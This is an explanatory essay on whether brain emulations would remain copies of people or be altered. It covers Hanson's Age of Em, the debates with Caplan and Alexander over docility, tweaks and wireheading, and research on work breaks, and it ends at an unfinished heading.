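# Would brain emulations remain copies of people, or be substantially altered once they run on computers?

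## What a brain emulation is and what it means to alter one

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces its signal processing closely enough to behave as that person would. Science fiction writers and futurists have discussed the idea for decades, usually as "mind uploading" or "whole brain emulation". The name "em" comes from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict what society would look like once emulations were cheap enough to do most jobs.

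Nobody has built a human em, so arguments about whether ems would remain copies of people or turn into something else are forecasts, based on what people know of brains, software and competition. The answer matters because in Hanson's scenario ems do nearly all the work and soon outnumber humans, so their character determines what the civilisation is like.

### How an em would be made

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that ems need three technologies: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers. None is good enough yet, but Hanson guessed that all three would be within roughly a century.

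Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve cell from section to section and marks the synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. People check the result by hand.

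This yields a wiring diagram. To simulate the brain, modellers also need a rule for each type of cell that describes what signals it sends out in response to those it receives, and how its connections strengthen or weaken with use. In one of the simplest rules, the cell adds up incoming pulses, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models follow the chemistry inside the cell, and researchers disagree about how much detail would be enough. At each small time step, a computer applies the rules to all the cells. Signals from cameras or a virtual world replace those from eyes and ears, and the outgoing signals control a robot or a virtual body.

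To carry out this procedure, nobody has to know how the brain produces a thought. Hanson explains why with a comparison from computing. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old machine. To move it to a new one, a programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Alternatively, the programmer could write an emulator, which is software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires knowing what the old processor does with each instruction, but nothing about the program. The brain's cell types are like the processor, and the person's particular pattern of connections is like the program. John Walker, reviewing the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016), similarly writes that an engineer can clone an electronic device without understanding it, by identifying each component, its value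 and what it connects to.

An emulation would inherit everything in the original person's mind, including memories, tastes, bad habits and the desires that evolution gave humans, even those that no longer serve any purpose. This distinguishes an emulation from an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or would report that there was none. It would also contain a great deal that its makers had copied without understanding, which directly affects how far they could go in changing it.

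### How far off a human em is

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. The largest piece imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It holds about 16,000 cells, and the researchers had fully checked 104 of them when they released the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the piece is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. Images of a whole brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

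Computers are further along. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues of 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But Lu's team took the connections from brain scans that average over blocks three millimetres wide, so the simulation did not reproduce any person's actual synapses. It showed that computers can simulate a network of that size, which is much easier than emulating a particular person.

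The cell models may be the hardest part. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) says that neuroscientists can now image synapses and many of the molecules in them, but cannot turn those images into models that reliably reproduce measured activity. Two synapses that look alike may behave differently. In Walker's terms, the microscope shows the components and connections but leaves out most of the values. Kording and colleagues propose using machine learning to estimate these values from tissue whose activity researchers recorded before imaging it, but they note that no large collection of such paired data exists.

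Attempts to emulate animals have not gone much better. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a researcher at the McGovern Institute points out that no one has yet successfully emulated a small worm whose nervous system is completely mapped. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the company's simulated fly a work in progress, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objects to descriptions of it as an upload. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect. The model's usefulness and feasibility are both in question.

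### Six ways an em could differ from the person

If all of that succeeds, an em might still come to differ from its original in six ways: through the conditions it runs under, selection, training, tweaks, redesign, and merging with other minds. People who disagree about "altered" ems are often thinking of different items on this list. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Ruth is a software engineer in her forties who is good at her job and content with it. A firm has scanned her brain and started running the em.

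The firm can choose how fast to run her. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth experiences about two years and nine months of subjective time in one calendar day. The firm can also pause her, copy her onto a second machine, or store her state and restart it later. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which for Ruth is every 0.3 seconds of clock time. She works in a virtual office, in a virtual body that never falls ill. None of this alters her mind. A copy made at noon has the memories and habits Ruth had at noon, and it diverges from her afterwards only because different things happen to it.

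Running conditions can still make an em look like another sort of creature from the outside. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), imagines an em surgeon who has one good night's sleep, after which the employer saves the rested state and starts a new copy from it whenever the working copy tires. If Ruth's firm did this, it would have an engineer for whom it was always nine o'clock on a good morning, though her need for sleep was exactly what it had been. (The trick suits only jobs that carry nothing over from one day to the next. A fresh Ruth can fix a self-contained bug, but she will not remember yesterday's.)

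The virtual body might alter Ruth even if nobody edits her brain. A brain receives hormones and other chemical signals from the body as well as sights and sounds, and Zanichelli and colleagues count these among the inputs an emulation needs. If Ruth's virtual body supplies them badly, her moods may shift. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist at the McGovern Institute, considers herself to be her body as much as her thoughts, and doubts that she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer.

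Selection means choosing which people to scan and which ems to copy. Suppose the firm considered 10,000 engineers and picked Ruth because she is quick, even-tempered and happy to work a twelve-hour day. Within a month there are a million copies of her. Hanson expects most em wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, a clan being all the ems copied from the same original person, and expects their members to be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Selection changes the make-up of the population without altering Ruth's mind, although a visitor might well conclude that somebody had engineered the ems to love work.

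Training changes Ruth's mind through ordinary learning. She spends ten subjective years mastering a new family of chips, which takes less than four calendar days at her speed, and the firm then copies the trained Ruth as often as it likes. She comes out with new skills and perhaps a shorter temper. Ten years of the same study would have done much the same to the biological Ruth, provided that the emulated cells alter their connections with use as living cells do. But training could also give an em more experience than any human has had. Ruth could live through 200 subjective years in ten weeks, and nobody knows what a person is like after that much experience. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones.

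A tweak is a small change made directly to a running em's model rather than through experience, such as altering the strength of one kind of signal. It leaves the way the parts work together as it was. Ruth's attention wanders in long debugging sessions, so a technician raises the effect of one signalling chemical by a tenth in a patch of her frontal cortex, watches her work for an hour, and then keeps the setting or goes back to the saved copy. Her memories are intact and she would say she was herself, but her mind has changed. She now responds differently to the same dull page of code because of the tweak, not because of anything she experienced. Alexander likens many such tweaks to psychiatric drugs. Hanson assumes 1,000 useful tweaks, as well as 1,000 scanned people, when he forecasts that em wages will fall close to the cost of hardware.

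Redesign alters the organisation of the emulated brain by adding, removing, replacing or rewiring whole parts. Technicians might replace the circuits Ruth uses to hold a few numbers in her head with ordinary computer memory. Her emulated brain would then be organised in a way that no human brain is. The technicians would need to know what the old circuits did for the rest of the brain, a kind of knowledge they didn't need in order to emulate it. The border between redesign and tweaking is blurred. Hanson thinks ems may expand or reduce particular brain regions. Adding five per cent more cells of the same kind to a region seems closer to a tweak, while tripling its size, with all the new connections that would require, seems closer to a redesign.

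Merging would join Ruth to another mind. Two copies of her spend a month writing two halves of a program, and the firm would like one engineer who remembers writing both. Each copy's brain has changed its own set of connections, and nobody has a procedure for combining the two sets into one working brain. Hanson mentions merging only as a variation on his main scenario. The main scenario does include a weaker kind of contact, in which two ems put matching brain areas into matching states of activity and so read the surface of each other's thoughts. Ruth might learn something from this, as she would from a conversation. A full merger would alter her mind itself, and merging with a colleague instead of a copy would produce an em with no single original.

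### What the disagreement is about

Hanson claims that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", because brains are complex and poorly understood. The word "usefully" matters because an em is stored data, and anyone with access could change the numbers in it at random. It is much harder to change them and still have a mind that works, let alone one that works better. Some accounts of Hanson's scenario leave out the tweaks. Walker's review on Fourmilab assumes that nobody will be able to change emulated brains "in any way", so ems keep every quirk and pathology of their originals. This makes the scenario easier to explain, but it is stricter than Hanson's claim.

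The dispute is over how far ems could usefully be altered, and how much a small alteration can change a person. Hanson argues that ems would stay recognisably human because their makers could make use of only selection, training and a limited stock of tweaks. Alexander argues in his review that even a few strong tweaks to attention and reward could remove most of what makes ems human. A third position is that access to the running software would allow deep redesign, and that ems would end up with minds organised unlike any person's.

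## The view that ems would stay close to the people they were copied from

Hanson thinks the way ems would be made limits how much they could be altered. A firm could copy a brain without understanding it, so it could own a working mind and still have very little idea how to build a better one. Brains are also extremely complicated, so the firm might find some small improvements by trial and error, but it could not usefully reorganise the whole brain.

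Peter McCluskey, in his review of the book, considers this one of the weaker parts of the scenario. He points out that Hanson also relies on the difficulty of understanding intelligence when he assumes that AI written from scratch would arrive slowly, so a big advance in understanding the brain could undermine both assumptions.

### Why access to the data would not be enough

Hanson calls the first part of the period he describes the "early opaque em era", and his discussion of mind-reading shows roughly how much he thinks technicians would know. He expects that if they tried to pair each part of one em's brain with the matching part of another's, they would succeed with the areas that receive signals from the eyes and ears, so they could make one em see and hear exactly what another does. They usually couldn't match the whole brain, although they would get further with two recently separated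 copies of the same person. They could also gather statistics on which patterns of activity go with which feelings, and use those to read an em's mood.

A technician could print out the strength of every synapse in Ruth's emulated brain and still not know which ones to change to make her a better programmer. In the Extropy mailing list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson compares the brain to legacy software, meaning old, tangled programs that still work but are hard to improve because nobody fully understands them.

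Some readers doubt that anyone could emulate a brain while understanding so little about it. Tom West, commenting under a critical review of the book on Econlib (2016), proposed keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that could be removed while leaving the rest working. West agreed, but could not imagine people learning to emulate brains without learning vastly more about every component. West added that they would then have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on.

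West's two points are not equally strong. Emulation does seem possible without a theory of thought. In his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, Randal Koene, who says he coined the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, calls emulation the most conservative approach to moving a mind to a computer, because people who understood more about how brains produce minds might have better ones. But that concerns only what people need to know before the first em runs. They could learn more afterwards by experimenting on ems, and Hanson needs to show that they would learn slowly.

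Not understanding the brain does not by itself rule out improving it. Evolution improved brains without anyone understanding how they worked, and a firm could copy Ruth a million times, change something different in each copy and keep whichever did best. This is hard because brains are complex. When many parts depend on one another, most changes to a single part do harm, and a substantial reorganisation requires several changes that help only in combination.

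Some invented numbers show how quickly blind search becomes impractical as more settings are changed together. Suppose the model of Ruth's brain has 1,000 settings with ten possible values each, and the firm tests a million copies at a time, for one subjective hour each, at 1,000 times human speed. Trying every value of every setting, one setting at a time, takes 10,000 tests, which the firm can finish in under four seconds. Trying every combination of three settings takes a week, four settings 47 years, and five about 94,000 years. A sensible search would not try every combination, so this doesn't prove that redesign is impossible, but it may explain why Hanson expects firms to find single adjustments easily and new arrangements of the brain hardly at all.

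Hanson limits his claim that minds would stay human to the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two on the calendar, and something stranger may follow. This forecast is less cautious than it sounds, because ems running at the speed he thinks typical would experience one or two thousand years in that time. For most of that period, some of the ablest minds ever to exist would have good commercial reasons to work out how to improve themselves.

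In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures in which his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent of futures overall.

### The changes Hanson allows

The "limited set of tweaks" could be quite large. In his wage forecast, Hanson treats 1,000 tweaks as a stage the em economy reaches, not as a maximum. He argues that by then so many ems can do any given job that nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. If each copy had just one of those tweaks, 1,000 scanned people would yield a million kinds of worker, and firms would presumably combine tweaks where they could.

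Besides changes in the size of brain regions, he allows for weaker inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting, but he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity entirely. The distinction makes sense if a capacity like language draws on circuits all over the brain, while the strength of a desire depends on a few signals that a technician could turn down. He compares reducing the desire for sex to making eunuchs, which people did for thousands of years without any theory of the brain. He still expects most ems to want sex and lasting romantic partners, and since they would not need sex to reproduce, he leaves the matter largely to individual choice.

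McCluskey reports that Hanson allows for tweaks making ems moderately cleverer, "at most doubling IQ", before further effort brings diminishing returns. Hanson's own chapter summaries give no figure. Doubling is hard to interpret because an IQ score is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and choose the scale so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores followed the same bell curve all the way up, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, or roughly one person in all of human history. The people worth copying would mostly start well above 100, so doubling their scores would put them beyond the range of the scale.

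An em like that would be outside the human range in one important respect, even if she kept the attachments and tastes of the person she was copied from. McCluskey thinks Hanson gives "somewhat plausible reasons" why such gains would have only small effects on the rest of his forecast, but expects few sceptics to accept them. He adds that if tweaks can raise intelligence this much, someone might apply them to an emulated bonobo and get a superhuman mind that wasn't copied from a human, a possibility Hanson's scenario leaves out. McCluskey thinks this would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions about how far brains can be tweaked.

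Hanson expects the discoveries to come early. His chapter *Variations* describes a first burst of exploration, after which the stock of feasible tweaks keeps growing slowly "but perhaps does not add much value". One would expect this pattern if firms quickly tried all the single adjustments and then had to look for combinations. The later tweaks would also help the most successful clans pull a little further ahead.

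Hanson also expects the most entrenched features of human nature to last longest. These are the features that support social interaction, those that embody shared standards, and those that humans have in common with most other mammals.

Social features last because anyone who changes them alone is at a disadvantage. If a technician removed one em's capacity for embarrassment, its colleagues would still have theirs and would find that em hard to work with. Railway gauges persist for a similar reason, since a line with a better gauge is no use if it can't connect to the others. The more recent parts of the brain evolved around older features that humans share with other mammals, such as fear and attachment to kin, so altering those features risks disrupting the newer parts.

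The protection for social features looks weaker in Hanson's world than in ours. He expects firms to create many ems in whole teams that start together, retire together and mostly socialise with one another. A firm that wanted workers who don't feel embarrassment could change the entire team at once, so nobody would have to deal with a colleague who was different. Changing a whole team at once wouldn't weaken the protection for old features, because that protection comes from how the parts of one brain depend on each other.

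### A thousand people, copied billions of times

Most of what is strange about Hanson's ems comes from things other than tweaks, such as how few people they would be copied from. The 1,000 leading clans, each made up of copies of one person, would supply most of a population of many billions, possibly trillions. With a world population of about eight billion, 1,000 originals would be one person in eight million. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson spoke of copies of the "few hundred most productive humans".

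Such a population would be unusual even if nobody altered the emulations. From research on which traits go with productive work, Hanson infers that ems would tend to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm. They would also tend to be married, religious and early risers, and might work 12 hours of each subjective day. Each trait is common among people today, but the combination is rare, and nearly all ems would have most of these traits.

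Age would have a similar effect. Hanson expects most ems to be at or near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more subjective years, and to differ from the young much as older people do now. They would prefer peace to excitement, lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust each other more.

Hanson expects poverty to cause much of the remaining change. He argues that people in poor societies put more weight on duty, religion, hierarchy and hard work, and that growing wealth has moved industrial societies towards leisure, tolerance and self-expression. Ems would earn wages near subsistence, so he expects their values to move back. In a reply to the sociologist Steve Fuller, he wrote that most of the changes in values he considers come from changes in income per head. If he is right, poverty would make Ruth more conservative, as it did her great-grandparents, without any editing of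 the scanned pattern of her brain.

Hanson can therefore say that almost all ems would be near the range of human variation, even though the average em would be far from the average human. His whole method depends on this, because he predicts em behaviour by taking what economists and psychologists have found out about people and applying it to people in unusual circumstances. Those findings would still be somewhat useful for predicting the behaviour of a workforce of obsessive high achievers, but much less so for minds that engineers had put together in a new way.

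### Would employers copy the most docile people instead?

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, accepts for the sake of argument that emulation works but disagrees with Hanson about who would be copied. In his June 2016 review on Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy "the most 'robot-like' humans", meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he thinks most of the detail in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The two also debated this at the Soho Forum, a New York debate series. According to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson said that people would copy the very best workers, and Caplan said that they would scan only the most docile.

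Caplan gave his reasons in a later post, where he argued that most humans would not regard ems as human, so they would feel little sympathy for them and the law would not protect them. Humans would also decide, at the start, which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, owners would follow their own interest, and Caplan argued in another Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones.

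Owners could even measure ability exactly, by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and recording what they achieved. After that, every copy would have to match the record or suffer for it. Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". (He doubts that ems would be conscious, so this prospect doesn't trouble him.)

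One of Hanson's replies is that workers have always varied in how much they put up with. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he notes that between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and that employees in rich countries now accept more ranking and open dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. He argues that historians still understand people of the past by comparing them with people today, and that ems somewhat more submissive than modern workers would be no harder to understand. He considers extreme submission implausible, as he had also told Scott Alexander.

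This works against a milder claim than the one Caplan made. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he told Hanson that the entire analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that copying robot-like people and enslaving them would make at least 90 per cent of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan replied with 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80 per cent.

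In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four items on the list as misreadings or points that Caplan had not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would have no personality "in a human sense", would never disagree with each other and would form groups only on command, which shows that his idea of docility goes well beyond obedience. Without those six, the figure would be 31 per cent. The sample is tiny and was scored by the two people having the argument, so the percentages prove little about the book.

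Hanson's better reply starts from a premise he says he and Caplan share, that competition would favour whatever mix of people, tweaks, training and working habits produced the most per subjective minute. He argues that the best evidence about that mix comes from the most productive people alive, and the ones he knows are not remotely robot-like. None of the dozens of articles on worker productivity he used in writing the book claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He asked Caplan to name workers who fitted the description or cite supporting research.

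Caplan could fairly answer that no researcher has studied workers whom an owner can copy, test and delete. But his owners would have trouble supervising their workers, a problem that most slave owners in the past did not have. McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, supposes that a human owner checks on the workers once a day. An ordinary em would live through about three years between checks, which he compares to the longest sea voyages of earlier centuries, and the fastest managers might live through millennia. A firm that waited for human instructions would lose to one whose managers could act on their own judgment, so at least some ems would need initiative. Even if they used it loyally on the owner's behalf, they would have plenty of personality, like a steward who runs an estate for years without supervision.

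Hanson has two further arguments about slavery itself. The first is that scanning would initially destroy the brain, so, according to *Caplan Debate Status*, the first people scanned must either expect their ems to be treated decently or die against their will. This gives a talented volunteer some bargaining power at the beginning, but it would not protect later copies if the firm broke its promises. The second is that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since an owner has to pay for the hardware anyway. This is convincing if free ems earn 10 per cent more than their running costs. It is much less convincing near the top of Hanson's range, where a free em earns four times her running costs and an owner who paid her nothing would keep three quarters of her wage.

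The two positions are closer than they seem on who would be copied. Hanson's own list of em traits includes agreeableness, conscientiousness and a readiness to work all day, and an employer choosing between two equally able engineers would surely take the one who complained less. But employers can only select from people who exist, and each extra demand shrinks the pool. If ability and docility are unrelated, only about 80 people in a world of eight billion would be in the top one in 10,000 for both. To fill 1,000 clans, employers would have to settle for about the top one in 2,800 on each. If very able people tend to be wilful, employers would have to lower their standards further.

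These arguments are about which people would be scanned, not about altering the copies. Caplan's ems would be docile, and Hanson's driven, because the people they were copied from were. An employer who wanted someone both brilliant and perfectly submissive, but could find no such person to scan, would have to try to make one by tweaking an em.

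## The view that small changes would be enough to make ems unlike humans

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks employers could make such a worker fairly easily. In his Slate Star Codex review, he doubts that emulation will arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, but he bases his argument about tweaks on Hanson's assumptions. He accepts that nobody in the em era will know how to design a mind from scratch, and that people will manage only "a few minor hacks". He expects technicians to alter brains in much the same way that someone who can't read a web page's code can usually still change its background colour by poking around in it.

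### How a few tweaks could add up

Alexander expects tweaks to be stronger and more precise than the psychiatric drugs he compares them to. A drug travels through the bloodstream, so a dose that sharpens attention also affects the heart and unrelated parts of the brain. A technician could reproduce the drug's effect in only one small region of an em's brain. Since there is no body to damage, the technician could also make the effect far stronger than a doctor would risk, switch it off in the evening, and restore a saved copy of the em if it did harm.

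Saved copies would also speed up the research. It is hard to experiment on a living human brain without killing the person, and governments forbid most of what a ruthless researcher might try. Alexander thinks the em world would remove both obstacles. A firm could give a tweak to 1,000 copies of Ruth, leave another 1,000 unchanged, and compare their work. This trial would be more sensitive than any a drug company can run, because the two groups would start out identical. The result might hold only for Ruth, but if 1,000 clans do nearly all the work, firms can afford to test each clan separately.

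Employers would then need ems who agreed to the tweaks, or a legal system that didn't require their consent. Alexander points out that Hanson already expects few regulations, and expects the em economy to bypass the moral objections of 99 per cent of people by copying the 1 per cent who don't share them. The tweaks would also ease the shortage of people who are both brilliant and docile, because an employer would only need a brilliant engineer who was willing to become someone who never thinks about anything except work, rather than one who was already like that.

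Ruth would keep her memories, her English and her knowledge of chips. But what a person does all day depends largely on what holds her attention, what she wants and what she enjoys, and Alexander thinks employers would set all three to suit the work. He predicts that ems would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", though his examples don't require a lobotomy, since none involves cutting anything out.

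### Suppressed sexuality

The first example starts from Hanson's suggestion that ems might turn down their desire for sex. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he explains that sex takes up time and attention, and imagines a switch that the em controls. He thinks such tweaks might also weaken romantic attachment without making ems less productive, and that many of the most productive ems might accept them.

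Alexander says he could suppress sexual desire today with enough Paxil, an antidepressant that often dulls it, and he expects the same change to be made to ems "about ten minutes" into the em era. He and Hanson therefore agree that the change is feasible but differ over how many ems would have it.

Paxil is a good precedent for only half of what Hanson describes, the loss of sexual desire. Somebody who loses interest in sex while taking an antidepressant may still love a partner of 30 years, and losing that attachment would be a much bigger change. People who feel no sexual desire are also plainly human. On its own, this example shows ems moving only a short way from the human average, which Hanson already accepts.

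### Permanent stimulants

Alexander's second example is a tweak modelled on Adderall and modafinil, drugs that people take to concentrate or stay awake. He considers addiction and damage to health their main drawbacks. An em has no body to damage, and if it became addicted, its employer could restore it from a backup. He adds that many of the mental side effects come from parts of the brain that aren't involved in the useful effect, so a targeted version could avoid them. Employers would then have no reason not to keep every worker on it throughout the working day.

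Alexander illustrates this with a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts. He says that if the em began to wonder about philosophy on the job, the employer could just raise his dose instead of deleting him. Unlike an ordinary bored worker, this em would be physically unable to daydream.

The backup solves less than Alexander suggests. Addiction and tolerance involve changes in the brain, so a faithful emulation would develop them too. Restoring an earlier copy of Ruth would remove the addiction, but, like the trick with the rested surgeon, it suits only jobs that carry nothing over from one day to the next. For a long project, her firm would need a second tweak to reverse the brain's adaptation to the first, or a drug schedule mild enough to avoid it. (How much real stimulants improve anyone's work is a further question.)

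### Wireheading

Wireheading means stimulating a mind's reward system directly, so that it feels rewarded whatever it does. Alexander notes that the word does not appear in Hanson's book about emulated minds. Surgeons can already stimulate reward areas with electrodes, and Alexander expects wireheading to become almost universal once it takes a line of code instead of an operation.

In the first of his two cases, ems control the switches to their own reward systems. He thinks arguments about leisure then become irrelevant, presumably because Ruth could enjoy fixing a bug as much as a two-week holiday. But she could feel just as good without fixing the bug. An em who earns little more than her running costs can't afford to spend many days like that, so competition would favour ems who rationed their use of the switch or didn't have one, and unrestricted switches seem unlikely to spread to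 everyone.

The second case is more worrying. Suppose Ruth's boss controls the switch, and she feels delight whenever she closes a bug and nothing when she thinks about her sister. Alexander considers this a more abject condition than slavery. A slave can hate the work and plan to escape, whereas Ruth would want to do exactly what her boss wanted.

The boss's switch also weakens Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery among ems. Besides the small saving on wages, Alexander mentions strong rule of law and the lower productivity of slaves. But slaves often work badly because they don't want to work, and the switch changes what Ruth wants, so her employer would gain extra effort as well as any saving on her wage. The remaining reason is the law, which would have to forbid the arrangement even when the em had agreed to it.

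Alexander doesn't discuss the practical difficulty that an employer can reward only what it can observe. If the switch responds to the number of bugs Ruth closes, she has an overwhelming motive to close them carelessly, or to write new ones and close those. Ordinary bonuses create the same temptation, but pride in the work and fear of embarrassment restrain it, and the switch would overpower both. The switch would therefore work best in jobs where somebody can easily check the output.

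In Alexander's darkest prediction, combining the switch with the stimulants would produce workers who think only about the task in front of them and never want to think about anything else.

### An economy with no human purposes left in it

Alexander compares this workforce to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The firm then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is profitable. Banks that lend only to grow replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries carrying raw materials to similar firms. If this happened everywhere, the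 economy could go on opening mines, building factories and settling other planets, but nobody would benefit.

The Slate Star Codex review treats ems as an early stage of this process. Ems with leisure still want things other than work and sometimes get them. At a later stage, ems get no leisure, and later still they are tweaked so that they no longer want it. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of fully tweaked ems and the Ascended Economy. The workers would look vaguely human, but he expects them to think like machines and produce the same things.

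He partly withdrew the wider claim in a follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, where he admits that he probably went too far. The first firms have to sell to humans, the next can sell to those firms, and so on, so every chain of customers should end with a human. He thinks the same is probably true of shareholders. A closed loop could exist in principle, for example if one firm made mining robots from steel, another used the robots to produce steel, and they paid each other in those products. But he expects such loops to form only by accident. He still worries about very long chains, in which each firm gets the next one's demands slightly wrong and the hundredth does nothing that any human would ask for.

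This retreat affects his picture of the economy more than his picture of the workers. In Hanson's scenario, humans who own investments become extremely rich, so a fully tweaked Ruth might spend her life designing a yacht for one of them. Her work would then serve a human purpose, the yacht owner's, but she would have none of her own apart from the work.

### Hanson's reply

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says Alexander underestimates how useful human behaviour and the design of the human mind are. Our habits and the parts of our brains exist because they helped our ancestors compete. Hanson agrees that the most competitive ems wouldn't be exactly like present-day people, but he thinks it would make more sense to repair old traits and find new uses for them than to throw most of them out.

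His first example is breaks, which he says reliably make people more productive, largely regardless of how motivated they are. Mind wandering distracts people from the immediate task but helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships and attend to office politics. Love and sex can help people form and maintain relationships.

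Hanson also uses Alexander as an example. Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still finds time to write long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson doubts that Alexander would get substantially more done if drugs made him forget about sex and concentrate on his immediate tasks, and thinks an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is". Hanson offers no assurances about the long term, and says only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era.

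The evolutionary part of this reply is weaker than the examples. Human traits helped our ancestors survive and have children, which isn't what a software firm wants from Ruth. Hunger, for example, was useful to our ancestors but would be no use to an em that never needs to eat. A trait's history gives an employer a reason to be careful about removing it, but an employer with spare copies can remove it from one and see what happens. The reply therefore depends on whether breaks, wandering attention and relationships help with the kind of work ems would do. Researchers have studied the first two in some detail.

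### Do breaks make people more productive?

According to Hanson's book, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6 per cent, which six minutes of rest would restore, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day.

Later results are more mixed. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples (2,335 participants) from experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks made people feel more vigorous, by 0.36 standard deviations, and less tired, by 0.35. The effect on vigour means that the average person who had a break felt more vigorous than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. The effect on performance was only 0.16 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with no effect.

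The effect of breaks varied with the type of work. Performance improved by 0.56 standard deviations after breaks from clerical tasks (based on only two samples) and by 0.38 after breaks from creative tasks. For breaks from demanding mental tasks, the estimated effect was slightly below zero. Ems would mostly do demanding mental work, so this estimate seems to count against Hanson, though in three of the samples the "break" from a memory test lasted ten seconds or less. Across all the samples, longer breaks went with better performance. Albulescu and colleagues conclude that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining tasks.

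An experiment by Schubert and Wang (2025), in *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, gives Hanson more support. They hired 832 lower-income workers in South Africa to do an online task that quickly exhausts attention, in five ten-minute segments. After two segments they asked each worker whether to rest or work through the third, then assigned 95 per cent of them to one or the other at random. Those assigned to rest, who listened to a relaxing recording, earned 23 per cent more in the last two segments than those who had worked throughout, enough to make up for the segment they missed. Everyone earned more for performing better, so the benefit probably didn't come only from restored motivation.

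But the rested workers caught up partly because the later segments paid more. If every segment had paid the same, and the other workers had done equally well in all three, the rested workers' two segments at 123 per cent would have been worth 2.46 ordinary segments, compared with 3 for the workers who took no break. An employer who cared about total output would have skipped the break, at least over so short a period.

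Breaks may also be most useful when workers keep thinking about the job. Texas McCombs' *Breaking Good* describes how Paul Green and two colleagues analysed 117,581 truckloads of fruit picked by 211 harvesters. Workers were less productive after a scheduled lunch break, but after an unplanned pause, such as waiting for a new trailer, they became 7.12 per cent more productive for every five minutes they had waited. Green thinks they rested physically while still thinking about the work. He reports similar results from a few studies of office work. But if physical rest accounts for much of the gain, a worker without a body would have less to recover from.

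*Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures* (2024) describes a rough counterpart to Alexander's em surgeon. Breaks made no difference to how well surgeons did six simulated tasks, although 81 per cent thought resting had improved their physical performance.

The evidence that breaks make people feel better is much stronger than the evidence that they improve difficult mental work. All of it comes from people with unmodified brains, so it can't rule out that technicians might find a tweak that removes fatigue itself. Hanson also expects many tasks to take about an hour, and firms to make many copies that last about as long as one task, which would hardly need breaks. The case for breaks is strongest for ems like Ruth, who have to carry a project in their heads from one day to the next.

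### Does a wandering mind notice things?

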